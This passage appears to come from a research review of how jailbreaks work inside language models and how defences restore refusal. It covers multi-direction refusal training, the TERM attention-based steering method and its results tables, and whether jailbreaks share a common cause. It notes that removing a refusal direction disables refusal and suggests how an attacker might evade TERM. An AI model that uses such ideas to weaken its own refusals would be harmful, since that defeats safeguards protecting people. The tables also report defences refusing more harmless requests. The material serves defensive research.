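At layer 11, the attack worked only if more than 90% of the mixture came from the attack's activations. At layer 31, close to the output, it still worked when 60% did and the rest came from the natural image. This may be because a small deviation at layer 11 has many more layers in which to grow.

The mixture follows only one straight line, from the attack toward another image, so the region could be wider in other directions. Outside the region, the model is unlikely to start with the chosen phrase, but it doesn't necessarily refuse. Still, an attack can evidently succeed without moving the early activations far into a region of compliance, like the attacks on image classifiers that stop just past a class border.

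### Training the model to refuse in several ways

If jailbreaks succeed by weakening one refusal direction, a model with several independent refusal directions should be harder to attack. Coalson and Hong trained models to have several. They found a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing, removed it from the hidden states at every layer and token, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests without it. They then looked for a new direction and repeated the training with all the directions found so far removed. Over ten rounds, the model had to learn to refuse in several different ways. Throughout, they trained it to answer harmless requests as the original model did.

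The experiments covered five models and six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded and the share of 50 XSTest requests that the model answered.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | XSTest answered before | XSTest answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
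| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

Attack success fell sharply in every model, even though Coalson and Hong re-optimised three of the six attacks against each trained model. The average share of requests the models answered fell only from 98.4% to 97.5% for ordinary instructions, but from 92.4% to 79.6% for safe requests that sound dangerous. Coalson and Hong's overall figure of 88.5% for harmless requests averages the two kinds, which obscures most of the second drop.

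Removing directions from the finished Llama-3-8B suggests that the training did create backups. Only 1% of harmful requests succeeded with all ten directions removed, compared with 97% in a version whose training had removed only the newest direction in each round. But the ten directions can't be the whole explanation, because the model still refuses without them and five of them were barely active on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that no single direction captures.

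It is less certain that the backups stop the attacks. A defence that trains the model against disturbances of its hidden states but doesn't require several refusal directions let 2.1% of attacks succeed, compared with 1.6% for Coalson and Hong's method. The difference was not statistically significant. With their method, though, the model answered more harmless requests (88.5% compared with 77.6%).

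### Adjusting hidden states during the answer

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, restored refusals without retraining the model or choosing a direction in advance. Their method monitors how widely a layer spreads its attention over the preceding tokens. The measure is close to 0 when attention is concentrated on a few tokens and close to 1 when it is even. If attention stays more spread out during the answer than it was at the end of the prompt, the method scales down what one layer adds to the hidden state:

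new output = input + ω · (original output − input).

The factor ω starts near 1, which leaves the layer's contribution almost unchanged, and can fall as low as −1, which reverses it. If a layer would add (2, −1), a factor of 0.5 makes it add (1, −0.5), and a factor of −0.5 makes it add (−1, 0.5).

The table gives averages over seven kinds of attack and two sets of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

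| Model | Attacks blocked before | Attacks blocked with TERM | Harmless requests refused before | Harmless requests refused with TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 97.0% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 98.4% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% | 89.3% | 13.7% | 6.8% |

The models blocked far more attacks and refused fewer harmless requests, so this repair was more selective than undoing the scenario. It worked less well on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The share of blocked attacks rose only from 66.7% to 68.4% on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-14B, it rose from 72.7% to 79.1%, but refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 2.9% to 7.4%.

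The method's selectivity depends on comparing attention with the prompt's own starting level. When Dang and colleagues removed that comparison on Llama, the method still blocked 93.7% of attacks but also refused 77.8% of harmless requests. Because a method can block most attacks simply by refusing most requests, a high blocking rate alone is weak evidence that an intervention has corrected what the jailbreak changed.

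Dang and colleagues left it to future work to test attacks spread over several turns of conversation and attacks designed to get around the method. To get around it, an attacker might, for example, look for prompts that succeed while keeping the model's attention concentrated.

### One cause or many

Coalson and Hong's measurements support the idea that different jailbreaks share a common cause. In ordinary models, six very different kinds of jailbreak all made the hidden states less similar to the refusal direction, by up to 83%, and removing that direction was enough to stop the models from refusing. Other researchers have found several directions that affect refusal, and these models may represent refusal that way. But if removing one direction is enough to disable refusal, the others aren't working as backups.

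The evidence that causes differ by prompt comes from examining earlier steps in the causal chain. In Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play prompts, the scenario and the closing instructions acted most strongly through different parts of Llama. Their effects also depended on each other. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7.

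Both accounts can be right if different prompts change different things early on that all end up weakening the same refusal signal. The locations of LOCA's patches on Llama are consistent with this. In early layers, the patches were mostly at tokens of the user's prompt, which differ from one jailbreak to the next, and in middle layers they were more often at the fixed tokens that introduce the answer.

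But LOCA's explanations don't yet establish that the causes differ. LOCA searches each prompt separately, so it could return a different set of patches each time even if many sets would work equally well. As one sign of this, Kumar and Ahuja found that LOCA worked about as well when they matched the tokens of the two prompts at random. A direct test would be to apply the patches from one jailbreak to others. If they restored refusal about as often as each jailbreak's own patches, the cause would be general.

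The best source for a patch meant to show what separates a successful jailbreak from a failed one is a failed jailbreak with nearly the same wording. Kumar and Ahuja copied from plain requests, which differ from the jailbreak in many ways unrelated to success. Chowdhury and colleagues used a closer match, copying the three attention heads' outputs from a prompt that lacked the scenario but kept the closing instructions. For some requests, this shorter prompt fails while the full one succeeds. The paper reports the effect over all requests, but the result for those requests alone would show how often the three heads account for the difference between failure and success.
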